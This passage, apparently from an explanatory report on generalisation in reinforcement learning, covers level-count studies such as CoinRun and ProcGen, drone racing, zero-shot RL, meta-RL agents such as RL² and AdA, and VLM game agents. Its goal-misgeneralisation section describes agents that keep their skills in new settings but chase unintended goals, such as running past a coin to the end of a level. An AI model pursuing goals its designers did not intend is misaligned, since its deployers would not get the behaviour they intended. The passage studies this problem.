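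### How many levels does an agent need?

In an early attempt to separate training from testing, OpenAI used *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through obstacle courses. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, took 58 levels from three Sonic games and held back 11 for testing. The test levels contained mostly familiar objects and scenery in new arrangements. OpenAI also ran a public contest that year in which agents played Sonic levels they had not trained on.

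The benchmark allowed a million steps of practice on each test level, about 18 hours of play, so its main scores do not measure zero-shot generalisation. Reaching the end of a level earned 9,000 points, plus up to 1,000 for speed. PPO averaged 1,489 when it learned each test level from scratch and 3,128 when it had first trained on the 47 training levels, so some of what it learned there carried over. People who practised on the training levels for two hours and then played each test level for an hour averaged 7,438. Nichol and colleagues also tracked PPO's scores on the test levels before it had practised on them. These scores barely rose after the first few million steps of joint training, although training continued for hundreds of millions.

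One of the comparison programs took no input from the screen. It tried button sequences and repeated the ones that had earned the most reward. Its average score was 1,904, higher than that of PPO trained from scratch. An agent can therefore earn reward on one level with a memorised routine that would be useless on another.

With only 47 training levels, it was difficult to tell whether an agent did badly because of a poor algorithm or too few examples. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) addressed this with CoinRun, a simple game that generates as many levels as needed. The character starts at the far left, and the only reward is a coin at the far right, beyond pits, monsters and other obstacles. The researchers trained agents on sets of levels of different sizes, for 256 million steps each, using either the network from DQN or the deeper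 one from IMPALA. They then fixed the agents' weights and tested them on new levels. The table gives the percentage of levels completed.

| Training levels | DQN's network, training levels | DQN's network, new levels | IMPALA's network, training levels | IMPALA's network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
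| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

An agent that solved nearly all of its 100 training levels still failed on a third of new ones, even though every level had the same rules, controls and goal. The deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels before it scored nearly as well on new levels as on those it had trained on, and DQN's network needed about 16,000. These numbers depend heavily on the game. In randomly generated mazes, the deeper network solved 99 per cent of its 16,000 training mazes but only 87 per cent of new ones, and it needed 64,000 training mazes to nearly close the gap.

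CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in ProcGen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, and found that it needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. Small training sets led to strong memorisation in almost every game. In many games, training scores eventually rose as the number of levels increased, whereas they usually fall when a network has more examples to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a varied set contains easy levels, and that what an agent learns on these helps it with harder ones. The standard test now uses 500 training levels, or 200 in an easier version. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that PPO still leaves a significant gap in all 16 games.

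In one ProcGen experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order and started again from the first whenever they failed, much as an Atari agent restarts the same game. In most games they became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers shuffled the order, test scores showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### Small changes to familiar games

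Ordinary Atari scores don't show this weakness, because the agent is tested on the same game it trained on. Researchers have tried to expose it by altering the games slightly. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, for example, used the alternative modes that many Atari games include. According to Kirk and colleagues, studies of this kind found that policies performed badly after even slight changes, and often failed when only the random seed was different.

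The best-known case is Breakout. In 2017 researchers at the company Vicarious trained a standard RL agent on the normal game, then moved the bat a little higher or put a wall in the middle of the screen. The agent played much worse, though a person would have needed little or no time to adjust. The researchers also tested their own system, Schema Networks, which learned rules of cause and effect between objects, such as what happens to a ball when it hits a bat, and used them to plan its moves. It coped much better with the variants because these rules still held when the layout changed. However, it was given a description of the objects on the screen, so it did not have to learn to find them in the pixels.

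### A drone that replays its turns

The same problem appears in current robotics. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing and colleagues, 2026) examines racing drones, which fly through gates at speeds that can exceed 80 kilometres an hour. RL agents have beaten human pilots on fixed tracks, but an agent trained on one track often crashes immediately on another. Even inexperienced human pilots can usually finish an unfamiliar track on their first attempt.

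Green and colleagues ran two tests to find out why. They took a policy trained on a track called BigS, where the first turn is to the right, and started it on a track called Kidney. It turned right there too, which was the wrong way, and crashed. For the second test, they added a gate to a familiar track, exactly on the path the policy already flew. The drone did not need to fly differently, but it observes the positions of the next two gates, so the extra gate changed its input, and it crashed just after passing through. The policy had learned a sequence of responses to one track's observations, not how to fly through gates in general.

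To fix this, the researchers trained a single policy in 96 simulated environments at once, each with its own track. A generator drew smooth closed curves and placed gates along them, so every track had a flyable route. When the reward on a track stopped changing, the system was likely to replace the track with a new one, and it made about 3,000 such replacements during training. The researchers then tested the policy 25 times on each of 40 unseen tracks. It completed 69.8 per cent of the attempts, compared with 2.4 per cent for the best earlier method and none for the single-track policies. A version that relied on a camera image and some information about the drone's own motion completed 60.8 per cent.

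The generalist was about 15 per cent slower than specialists trained on each of four well-known tracks, with the gap ranging from 9 per cent on one track to 37 per cent on Kidney. The generalist also flew a real drone around all four tracks without further training. Fine-tuning it on a single track produced faster laps than training a specialist from scratch, in less than a quarter of the training iterations. The loss of speed was therefore modest here, and engineers could remove it by fine-tuning when they needed the fastest lap on a known track.

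The 69.8 per cent result mostly shows how well the policy handles new tracks like those it trained on, because 31 of the 40 test tracks came from the same generator as the training tracks. Green and colleagues did not establish how the policy would cope with moving gates, new obstacles or very different track designs.

### What helps, and by how much

More varied training has produced the largest gains. In CoinRun, increasing the number of training levels from 500 to 4,000 raised the score of a network deeper than DQN's from 80 to 96 per cent on new levels. Changing the network also helped. With 500 training levels, the deeper network scored about ten points higher than DQN's, although with only 100 it had no advantage. In ProcGen, DQN's network almost completely failed to learn, while widening the deeper network improved both training efficiency and performance on new levels.

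Cobbe and colleagues also tried standard methods for preventing a network from fitting its training examples too closely, known as regularisation. In the CoinRun experiments, they trained agents on 500 levels with each of these changes:

- An L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small.
- Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.
- Batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network on a steady scale.
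- Data augmentation, which in this case covered parts of the screen with randomly coloured rectangles.

All four methods improved scores on new levels, though dropout helped less than the L2 penalty. Combining all but dropout worked only slightly better than the best single method, so they may all address much the same problem. Making the agent act more randomly helped more than any of them. The researchers did this either by sometimes replacing the agent's action with a random one or by rewarding it more for varying its choices. These agents learned more slowly, so their training runs lasted twice as long as most of the others. But an earlier study of maze-playing agents, by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, found that adding randomness through sticky actions and random starting positions often failed to prevent memorisation.

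Random actions may help because they take the agent to places it would otherwise never see. *Explore-Go* (2024) has the agent explore at the start of each episode so that it practises from more situations. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers training on more varied stored experience. Exploration should help most when the agent could have reached the test situations during training, which *Explore-Go* calls reachable generalisation. For example, an agent exploring a maze can reach a new starting point in that maze, but not a different maze. Good results in a reachable test are weaker evidence of generality, because the agent may already have practised in the situations being tested.

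The drone study allows a more detailed comparison because Green and colleagues measured how much several changes contributed. They score each track as 1 divided by the lap time in seconds, or zero after a crash, so a five-second lap scores 0.2.

| Training method | Average score on unseen tracks |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of tracks, no L2 penalty | 0.100 |
| Tracks replaced at random, no L2 penalty | 0.097 |
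| Tracks replaced when progress stops, no L2 penalty | 0.111 |
| Full method, but with gates placed at random | 0.081 |
| Full method | 0.165 |

Replacing tracks at random made the results slightly worse, but replacing them at the right time improved the score by about 10 per cent. The L2 penalty appears to have raised the score by a further 50 per cent or so, though a penalty ten times larger made the results worse. Using smooth curves instead of randomly placed gates roughly doubled the score, but most of the test tracks came from the same generator as the curves, which favours them in the comparison. Adding memory to the network lowered the score by 13 per cent, perhaps because the drone's observations already contained what it needed.

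In experiments cited by *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents that observed the context directly did not always do better than agents trained on the same variety of contexts without observing them.

When engineers know the physics of a task, they can make up for a lack of variety in the training contexts. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, train an agent in one context and calculate what would have happened in slightly different ones. Suppose a cart ends a step at position 2.00 when friction is 0.5, and its position falls by 0.4 per unit of added friction, according to the equations of motion. With friction of 0.6, it would end at about 2.00 − 0.4 × 0.1, or 1.96. The method adjusts the reward in the same way and adds the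 calculated experience to the training data.

Chapman and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the resulting error in the action values grows at most with the square of the distance from the training context. Doubling the change in friction can quadruple the bound on the error. They report results comparable to those from training across many contexts. But the method requires knowing how the physics and rewards depend on the context, which is realistic for a robot with a known design but much less so for an unfamiliar video game.

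### New rewards without new training

An agent that has explored a building has learned much that would help it reach any room, but a policy trained to reach the kitchen does not make that knowledge available for other goals. Zero-shot RL, in the narrower sense, is meant to separate knowledge of the world from any particular reward, so that the agent can pursue a new reward immediately.

One method uses successor features. It describes each situation by a list of features, φ(s), and assumes that any reward of interest is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w · φ(s). Before it knows the weights w, the agent learns the total discounted amount of each feature that it can expect after each action:

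ψ(s, a) = average of φ(s₁) + γ·φ(s₂) + γ²·φ(s₃) + …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the situations that follow. The value of an action is then Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a).

For example, the features might record whether the agent has just picked up an apple or a pear. Going left leads to an expected 2 apples and 0.5 pears, and going right to 0.5 apples and 1.8 pears. If only apples earn a point, left is worth 2 and right 0.5. If only pears earn a point, left is worth 0.5 and right 1.8. If an apple earns one point and a pear loses two, left is worth 1 and right −3.1. The agent needs only multiplication and addition to evaluate each reward.

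There are two difficulties. People have to choose features that can express the rewards they will later want. The expected amounts also depend on what the agent does after its first move, and that should change with the reward. Forward-backward representations address both. They use two networks, F and B, and a family of policies, each labelled by a list of numbers z.

1. The system trains F and B on recorded experience without rewards. F(s, a, z) summarises where policy z will lead after action a in situation s, while B(s′) summarises s′ as a possible destination. Their product, F · B, estimates how often the policy will visit s′, with later visits discounted, relative to how common s′ is in the data. Each policy z chooses the action with the highest value of F(s, a, z) · z.
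2. When a new reward arrives, the system takes a sample of recorded situations and finds the reward for each. It then computes z_R, the average of R(s)·B(s) over the sample.
3. The agent follows policy z_R. The value of an action is now F(s, a, z_R) · z_R.

The last formula works because an action's value is the sum, over all destinations, of how often the agent will visit each one multiplied by the reward there. F is the same for every destination, so it can be moved outside the sum, and the remaining sum is z_R. The weights do not change in steps 2 and 3.

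This is an elegant solution when the recorded data cover the environment well. Jeen shows that when they do not, the networks overestimate the value of actions missing from the data. In a simple maze, this became worse as the datasets became smaller and less varied. In one demonstration, he removed every leftward move from the data and asked for policies to reach two different goals. The standard method reached neither goal, but a version that lowered the values of unrecorded actions reached both by combining pieces of the routes that remained.

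When Jeen added noise to the observations, the agent could misjudge where it was, which reward it was supposed to pursue, or both. He gave the networks memory to deal with this. The method itself has two further limits. Because the list z has a fixed length, it can represent rewards imprecisely when they depend on fine distinctions between situations. Someone also has to supply the reward for the sample in step 2, so the agent does not work out the goal for itself.

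### The right skills and the wrong goal

Some agents fail on unfamiliar levels by crashing or wandering about. Others show goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal that its designers did not intend.

CoinRun is the standard example. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

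The original CoinRun test could not have revealed this, because its new levels also had the coin at the far right. An agent with either goal could have scored 98 per cent. Generating more levels does not help if the coin is in the same place in all of them. Kirk and colleagues similarly criticise tests that create levels only from random seeds, because researchers cannot control what varies. They recommend combining random generation with features that researchers can set directly, such as the position of a coin. Even then, the generalisation gap would not distinguish an agent that runs past the coin from one that falls into the first pit, since both receive no reward.

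Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which goal an agent will pursue. They trained 12 agents to each find one object, such as a red cross or a blue ring, in a series of mazes. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object, for 108 agents in all. They placed each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs, some with colours or shapes that had never appeared in training.

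The agents' choices between two objects were mostly consistent, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, and used the scores to predict the results for pairs they had left out. They correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of cases. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. After training on the second goal, the agents also still favoured features of the first to some extent, even when the second goal did not share them.

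Their explanation is a small model in which each feature has a value and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed target, and features that the network learns more easily receive more of the increase. If the target is 4 and shapes receive four times as much as colours, training on a red cross gives 3.2 to "cross" and 0.8 to "red". If the agent then trains on a red ring, "red" already supplies 0.8, so only 3.2 remains to be shared. "Red" rises to 1.44, and "ring" receives 2.56 instead of the 3.2 it would have received without the earlier training. The agent would now prefer a black cross to a black ring, although the ring was its more recent goal.

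In the full model, training on one feature can also affect the value of another. The model represents each agent with ten numbers, compared with 4.8 million weights in the network. When Brown and Young fitted the model's settings only to agents trained on one object, it predicted the choices of agents trained on two objects better than the alternatives they tried. A version that left out the order of training did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the differences between agents.

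The experiments used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent. The preference for shape probably comes from the convolutional network, since earlier studies found the same preference in such networks. To predict the goals of another kind of agent, researchers would need to measure which features it learns most readily.

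## Can an agent learn how to learn, so that it adapts without new training?

On some tasks, such as choosing which of two identical levers gives a reward, an agent can succeed at the first attempt only by luck. A network with frozen weights then has to rely on in-context adaptation, which is the main aim of meta-reinforcement learning. Designers train an agent on many tasks so that it acquires a procedure for learning new ones, which then runs in the agent's memory without changing its weights.

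### A bandit with two arms

The simplest example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, called arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. Each task lasts ten pulls. The better arm is on the left in half of all tasks and on the right in the other half, and it stays on the same side throughout a task.

An agent that always pulls the left arm earns 9 on average in half the tasks and 1 in the other half, or 5 overall. A better rule is to try one arm, then stay after a win and switch after a loss. The first pull earns 0.5 on average. Its result points to the good arm with probability 0.9, because the good arm wins and the bad arm loses with that probability. The same is true of every later result, so each of the nine remaining pulls earns 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on average, and the total is 0.5 + 9 × 0.82 = 7.88.

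Training can produce this rule in a network with just two weights, w and b. Let a be 1 if the last pull was on the left and −1 if it was on the right, and let r be 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The network pulls left next with probability

P(left) = σ(w·a·r + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. The product a·r is 1 after a win on the left or a loss on the right, both of which suggest that the left arm is good. A large w therefore makes the network follow the evidence, while b is a fixed preference for the left.

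With both weights at zero, the network chooses at random and earns 5. If w rises until the network follows the evidence 70 per cent of the time, it earns 6.15, and 7.88 if it always does. Raising w increases the reward whichever arm is good, so RL keeps raising it. Raising b helps in tasks where the left arm is good and hurts equally in the others, so the updates to b cancel out.

After training, the weights can stay fixed and the network will still change its behaviour within a few pulls of a new task, because a and r change. A longer memory would help it more. An agent that keeps a running tally of the evidence for each arm, and always pulls the arm that is ahead, earns about 8.38. To learn that rule, the network needs an internal state that it updates at every pull.

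### RL²: a slow algorithm that trains a fast one

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, applied this idea to larger problems. They used a recurrent neural network, which passes an internal state from each step to the next. Training goes as follows:

1. Draw a task at random from a family, such as a bandit with new payout probabilities or a maze with a new layout.
2. Let the agent make a fixed number of attempts at it. At each step, the network receives the current observation, its last action, the reward that followed, and a signal that shows whether an attempt has just ended.
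3. Keep the internal state from one attempt to the next, and clear it only when a new task begins.
4. After many tasks, use an ordinary RL algorithm to adjust the weights so that the total reward over all the attempts at a task goes up.

The name stands for RL applied to RL. The ordinary RL algorithm changes the weights slowly, over many tasks, and the trained weights then work as a fast learning algorithm that stores what it learns in the agent's internal state. Nobody has to program the agent to explore. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, explains that an agent that maximises reward over several attempts has to find out quickly which task it is facing, because what it learns early helps it get more reward later.

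Duan and colleagues compared the trained network with algorithms people designed for the same problems. The table gives average total rewards on new tasks.

| Problem | Random choice | Best hand-designed algorithm | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| Bandit, 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Random small worlds, 10 attempts | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
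| Random small worlds, 100 attempts | 999.4 | 1,973.9 | 1,913.7 |

The learned algorithm did at least as well as hand-designed ones when time was short, but worse on longer problems. When the researchers trained the same network to copy the best hand-designed algorithm, it did equally well, so the gap on the 50-armed bandit came from the slow algorithm's failure to find good enough weights.

They also trained an agent to find a target in 1,000 small mazes, seen from a first-person view, and tested it on 1,000 new ones. Successful routes took an average of 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second, so the agent was using what it remembered from the first. In larger mazes than any it had trained on, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8. But the agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again. These figures come from the best of several training runs,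 and the runs differed greatly.

### Adapting through weights, or from recorded learning

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, prepares a network for new tasks in a different way. It looks for starting weights θ from which one or a few ordinary updates achieve a lot:

θ′ = θ − α·∇L(θ)

L is the error on the new task, ∇L is the rate at which the error changes with each weight, and α is the step size. Training sets θ so that the error is low after the update, at θ′, even if it is high before.

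The two conflicting games from the discussion of interference, with errors (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², show why this helps. A shared network gets stuck at w = 0, with an error of 1 on both. But 0 is a good starting point for learning either game, because one update with a step size of 0.25 moves w halfway to that game's ideal value and cuts the error to 0.25.

MAML changes the weights for every new task, so it is a fast form of fine-tuning and does not show generality in the third sense. One advantage it has over RL² is that engineers can keep updating the weights if a task is very unfamiliar, whereas the algorithm that RL² learns may have no useful response to such a task.

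In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind published Algorithm Distillation, which learns from recordings and then keeps the weights fixed. They recorded an RL agent's entire training on each of many tasks, from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones, and trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Ordinary behaviour cloning, by contrast, copies how an expert plays. Suppose a recorded agent scored 10 points early on, 40 later and 90 at the end. To predict the actions that follow a run of 40-point attempts, the transformer has to predict slightly better play.

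On a new task, the transformer's own attempts become the history, and it continues them with better ones. Its input has to be long enough to hold several attempts, because a single attempt shows little improvement. In experiments with mostly simple environments, it could learn new tasks in fewer attempts than the algorithm it had copied. This approach, now known as in-context reinforcement learning, avoids the difficult search for good weights in RL², but it requires first running a separate RL agent on every training task. Language models also adapt from what is in their input, for instance in puzzle games.

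### XLand: generating the tasks

All these methods need a large supply of related tasks. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind built XLand to generate such tasks (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021). Each XLand task combines a world, a game and, usually, one or more other players.

The generator builds each world by fitting together blocks of terrain on a grid, with ramps and raised floors, then scattering cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. A game gives each player a goal made of simple relations, such as holding an object, being near it or seeing another player. The generator can negate these relations and join them with "and" or "or". Hide and seek needs only one relation, because the seeker's goal is to see the hider and the hider's goal is not to be seen. A player earns a point for each moment its goal is satisfied, up to 900 in a two-minute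 run.

Most random tasks are useless for training, because the agent either can't do them at all or can do them already. Before using a task, the system therefore runs it ten times with the agent and ten times with a control policy that acts at random. It accepts the task only if three things are true:

- The agent rarely gets a high score, so it has something left to learn.
- The agent usually beats the random policy, so its actions already make some difference.
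- The random policy does badly, so the task is not trivially easy.

With one possible group of settings, the system rejects any task on which the agent ever scores above 450, and any on which it fails to beat the random policy by at least 2 points in all ten runs. The best settings change as the agent improves, so DeepMind trained several agents at once and occasionally replaced a weaker one with a copy of a stronger one, slightly altering the copy's settings.

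Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents this way, each learning at first from the best agent of the previous generation. The final agent scored at least one point on 95 per cent of the held-out test tasks. The researchers found that the rest were impossible, usually because the agent had to make an opponent hold something or stand somewhere. But one point is a low bar. The agent's median score was 112 per cent, where 100 is the score of the best mixture of other trained agents, not of a person or a perfect player.

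This agent had one attempt at each task and could not observe its reward, but it still experimented to some extent. When it had to place a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow cube while keeping those two apart, it shuffled the cubes for about 50 seconds, looked at the result, and stopped when the arrangement was right.

### The Adaptive Agent

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) combined XLand with the RL² method. They considered MAML and similar methods efficient but often unstable and short-sighted. Their Adaptive Agent (AdA) observes its reward, gets several attempts at each task, and keeps its memory until the task changes.

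They also gave the agent something to discover. In the new version of XLand, a task can include rules like those of a toy chemistry set. When a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, for example, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. To make a single-player task, the generator does the following:

1. It picks a goal, such as holding a black cube.
2. It adds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in order to produce the objects the goal requires.
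3. It adds up to ten objects that play no part in the solution, and dead-end rules that can destroy objects the player needs.
4. It hides some of the rules, or parts of them.

The design allows more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks, and AdA's training drew on a pool of 25 billion. Bauer and colleagues again needed a way to choose among them, and the best method they tried was prioritised level replay. The system keeps an archive of 1,000 promising tasks. It repeatedly draws a new task from the pool and measures how far the agent's value predictions are from what happens next:

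|r + γ·V(next) − V(now)|

This is the same kind of error that drives learning in the noughts and crosses table. If the new task's error is larger than the lowest error in the archive, the new task replaces the one with that error. The agent trains only on tasks from the archive.

The system measures this error on the agent's last attempt. Surprises are normal in early attempts, while the agent is exploring, but a surprise at the end suggests that it hasn't mastered the task. With this method, the tasks in the archive became more complex over time, although the selection rule doesn't refer to complexity.

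AdA's network had 353 million weights, 169 million of them in the transformer that served as its memory. Training lasted 100 billion steps, which would be more than a century of play even if each step were a single frame of video. It took five weeks on 64 specialised processors, including a week to train a smaller "teacher" network that AdA imitated at first.

### Results over repeated attempts, and against people

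Bauer and colleagues tested AdA, with its weights fixed, on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. They compared each score with the score of a version of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks. AdA did better with more attempts on over 80 per cent of the tasks. It improved most between one attempt and two, and kept improving up to 13, though training had never included more than six. Learning to adapt did not make its first attempts worse, as they were as good as those of an agent trained only for single attempts.

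In one task, the player has to hold a black cube, but there is none in the world. One of two hidden rules creates the cube, and the other destroys the objects needed to make it. AdA tried combinations in its first attempts. Once it found the right pair of objects, it collected them more and more directly, and with eight attempts it performed almost as well as the fine-tuned version. This is a clear case of in-context adaptation, because even a skilled agent could not have known in advance which pair would work.

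The researchers compared AdA with 100 human players on 30 tasks they had designed by hand. Each player first practised on 23 easier tasks. People can't clear their memories as AdA can, so each player had only one session on a given task, with a set number of attempts between one and eight. Both AdA and the players improved with more attempts, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the players'.

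The result supports the claim that AdA adapts about as fast as people on tasks of this type. It is weaker evidence that AdA plays as well as people, because the human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, and some tasks required very precise control. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which rarely comes up in XLand. The people had also prepared with 23 practice tasks and a lifetime of handling objects, while AdA had a century or more of experience in XLand.

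AdA clears its memory after each task, so however quickly it adapts, it does not keep learning in the fourth sense.

### Size, memory and variety

Several experiments changed one part of AdA at a time. Most used a single training run per setting. Their set-ups also differed, so scores cannot be compared across experiments.

Larger transformers did better, over a range from 6 million to 265 million weights. The benefit grew when the agent had more attempts, so size helped adaptation more than it helped first attempts. The benefit also depended on having a teacher. Without a teacher, the largest network did much worse than a network with 23 million weights.

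A longer memory also helped, even when the shorter one could in theory cover all the attempts. The kind of memory mattered even more. An ordinary recurrent network, like the one in RL², could not adapt in XLand, but it reached most of the transformer's performance once it could look up stored records of earlier moments. Agents trained on up to six attempts stopped improving after 13 attempts, while those trained on up to 24, with a longer memory to match, kept improving for over half an hour of play.

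To test the effect of variety, Bauer and colleagues compared the pool of 25 billion tasks with a pool of 200 million. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, especially the larger agents. Big networks apparently overfit even 200 million tasks. Complexity also mattered, since a larger network helped less when the tasks were simple.

### New kinds of task

A new XLand task is a new combination of familiar objects, relations and rules. Meta-World, a robot-arm benchmark that Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2019, allows a harder test. In its easiest version, the agent trains on one task, such as pushing a block to various places, and then has to push it to new places. In a harder version, called ML45, the agent trains on 45 tasks and then has to adapt to five others, which might require a kind of movement it didn't need in training.

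Yu and colleagues found that the methods of the time, including RL² and MAML, adapted reasonably well to new positions but far less well to new kinds of task. These methods also struggled to learn even ten different training tasks at once, so part of the weakness may come from joint training rather than adaptation.

The gap persists in recent work. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most methods did well on the Meta-World task they were trained on but worse on unseen tasks. Performance dropped least with the paper's own method, which describes each stage of a task by a verb and a noun. But the methods produced ordinary policies, not agents trained to adapt.

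*Vintix II* (2026) gives the broadest recent results for in-context RL. It trains a transformer to choose good actions from a record of what has happened in a task, and tests it on 46 unseen tasks in ten domains. Given a few expert demonstrations of each new task as input, the transformer achieved the following scores in four of the domains, where 100 per cent matches the demonstrator.

| Domain | Score on unseen tasks |
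|---|---|
| MetaDrive (driving) | 102% |
| ControlGym (industrial and physical control) | 100% |
| SinerGym (heating and cooling buildings) | 92% |
| CityLearn (managing buildings' energy use) | 78% |

On the five held-out tasks of ML45, the agent scored 8.2 per cent higher than REGENT, an earlier agent that also adapts from demonstrations. Its weights stayed fixed, so the results count towards the third sense of generality. But the demonstrations showed the agent what to do, whereas AdA had to find this out for itself. *Vintix II* tests that ability separately by starting the agent with an empty record. The unseen tasks also came from domains in which the agent had trained, so its score of 100 per cent in ControlGym is weak evidence of how it would perform in a new domain.

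### Where does the generality come from?

A learned learning rule can do worse than random choice outside the family of tasks it was trained on. Suppose the good arm of the bandit now changes sides after every pull. The evidence from each pull is as reliable as before, but it now points to the arm that is about to turn bad. An agent that stays after a win and switches after a loss earns 0.18 per pull after the first, and 2.12 in total, less than half of what random choice would earn. A network trained on these tasks would learn to do the reverse and earn 7.88. Neither rule is more general than the other, because each fits the tasks that somebody chose for its training.

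An unbalanced choice of training tasks can also discourage adaptation. If the left arm is good in 95 per cent of the training tasks, always pulling left earns 8.6 on average, while starting on the left and following the evidence one pull at a time earns 8.24. Training may then favour always pulling left, which earns only 1 when the right arm is good. *Connect the Dots* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, proves a similar result for a simple RL algorithm with two actions. The policy learns to respond to the situation if the training tasks are balanced enough; otherwise, it acquires a fixed preference for one action and does poorly outside its training tasks.

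Critics of meta-RL can therefore argue that its generality comes from the designers, who decided what the agent would practise. XLand partly supports this argument. People chose its shapes, relations and types of rule, and AdA failed at using one object as a tool, which its training tasks almost never required. In early tests by Bauer and colleagues, human demonstrations sometimes helped AdA remarkably, but they could not make up for what was missing from its training. The figure of 10⁴⁰ tasks is also less impressive because it counts combinations of a short list of parts.

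The usual reply is that a system can widen the range of training tasks automatically. AdA's training tasks were selected automatically and became harder as the agent improved. In the 2021 experiments, removing only automatic task selection cut scores on the agent's weaker tasks by about 65 per cent. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) adds variety by changing the conditions during an attempt rather than only between attempts. It reports better generalisation, even though the agents did not visit a wider range of situations.

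This reply is only partly convincing. Automatic selection is clearly better than random choice at picking which tasks in a space an agent practises, but it cannot add anything the space does not contain. When DeepMind wanted tasks with hidden rules to discover, people had to extend XLand by hand. Stooke and colleagues described their process as limited by both the agent's network and what the environment could express. A program that could generate new kinds of object, rule and goal would be a better answer, although it would also need a way to identify which of them were worth learning.

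How much this matters depends partly on how well a simulator can ever represent the world. Jeen contrasts two views. One, the "big world" hypothesis, is that the world will always be too large and complex to model accurately. The other is that deep networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which would make good simulators more feasible. Jeen considers some mismatch between training environments and the real world inevitable. If he is right, an agent with fixed weights will eventually meet a task for which its learned procedure is wrong, and a longer memory alone will not correct that procedure.

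## Do agents built on large pretrained models transfer to unfamiliar games?

AdA learned about objects only from XLand. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes in pictures and text and produces text, is trained on a huge collection of web pages and images before it plays any game. It can usually explain what a key is for or why a character should avoid spikes. Several research teams have turned such models into game agents, hoping that this knowledge will carry over to games the agents have never played.

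If an agent built on a large pretrained model does well at a new game, its skill could come from pretraining, from copying recorded human play, or from its own trial and error. Most systems combine at least two of these, so the score alone rarely shows where the skill came from.

### From the screen to a button press

The simplest way to connect a VLM to a game is to have it write its move as text. *Odysseus* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with Super Mario Land, a Game Boy platform game. The model receives the current frame and a prompt that explains the rules and lists the buttons. It describes the screen, reasons about what to do, and names up to two buttons. Software holds those buttons down for a fixed number of frames, then sends the model the latest frame.

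The game pauses while the model generates its output, but most commercial games keep running, so an agent that plays them in real time has to issue several actions at once. In *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる*, an article for the Japanese games site AUTOMATON, Kaneko (2026) describes how an agent called Lumine 2 does this. It sends keyboard and mouse commands in batches of six every 200 milliseconds, or 30 commands a second.

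NitroGen, a gamepad-playing agent from Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, leaves out language altogether. Its network looks at a single frame and produces the next 16 gamepad states together. It learns to do this by flow matching, in which training mixes a recorded action a with random noise ε:

a_t = (1 − t)·ε + t·a

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded action). The network receives the mixture and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the action. If the player pushed the stick to 0.8 and the noise was −0.2, the mixture at t = 0.5 is 0.3 and the correct output is 1. To play, the agent starts from fresh noise and takes 16 small steps in the directions the network predicts. This method can choose between different sensible actions. If half the recorded players went left round a tree and half went right, the agent can pick one side, whereas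 a network that predicted the average action would steer it into the tree.

### What a model can do with no game training

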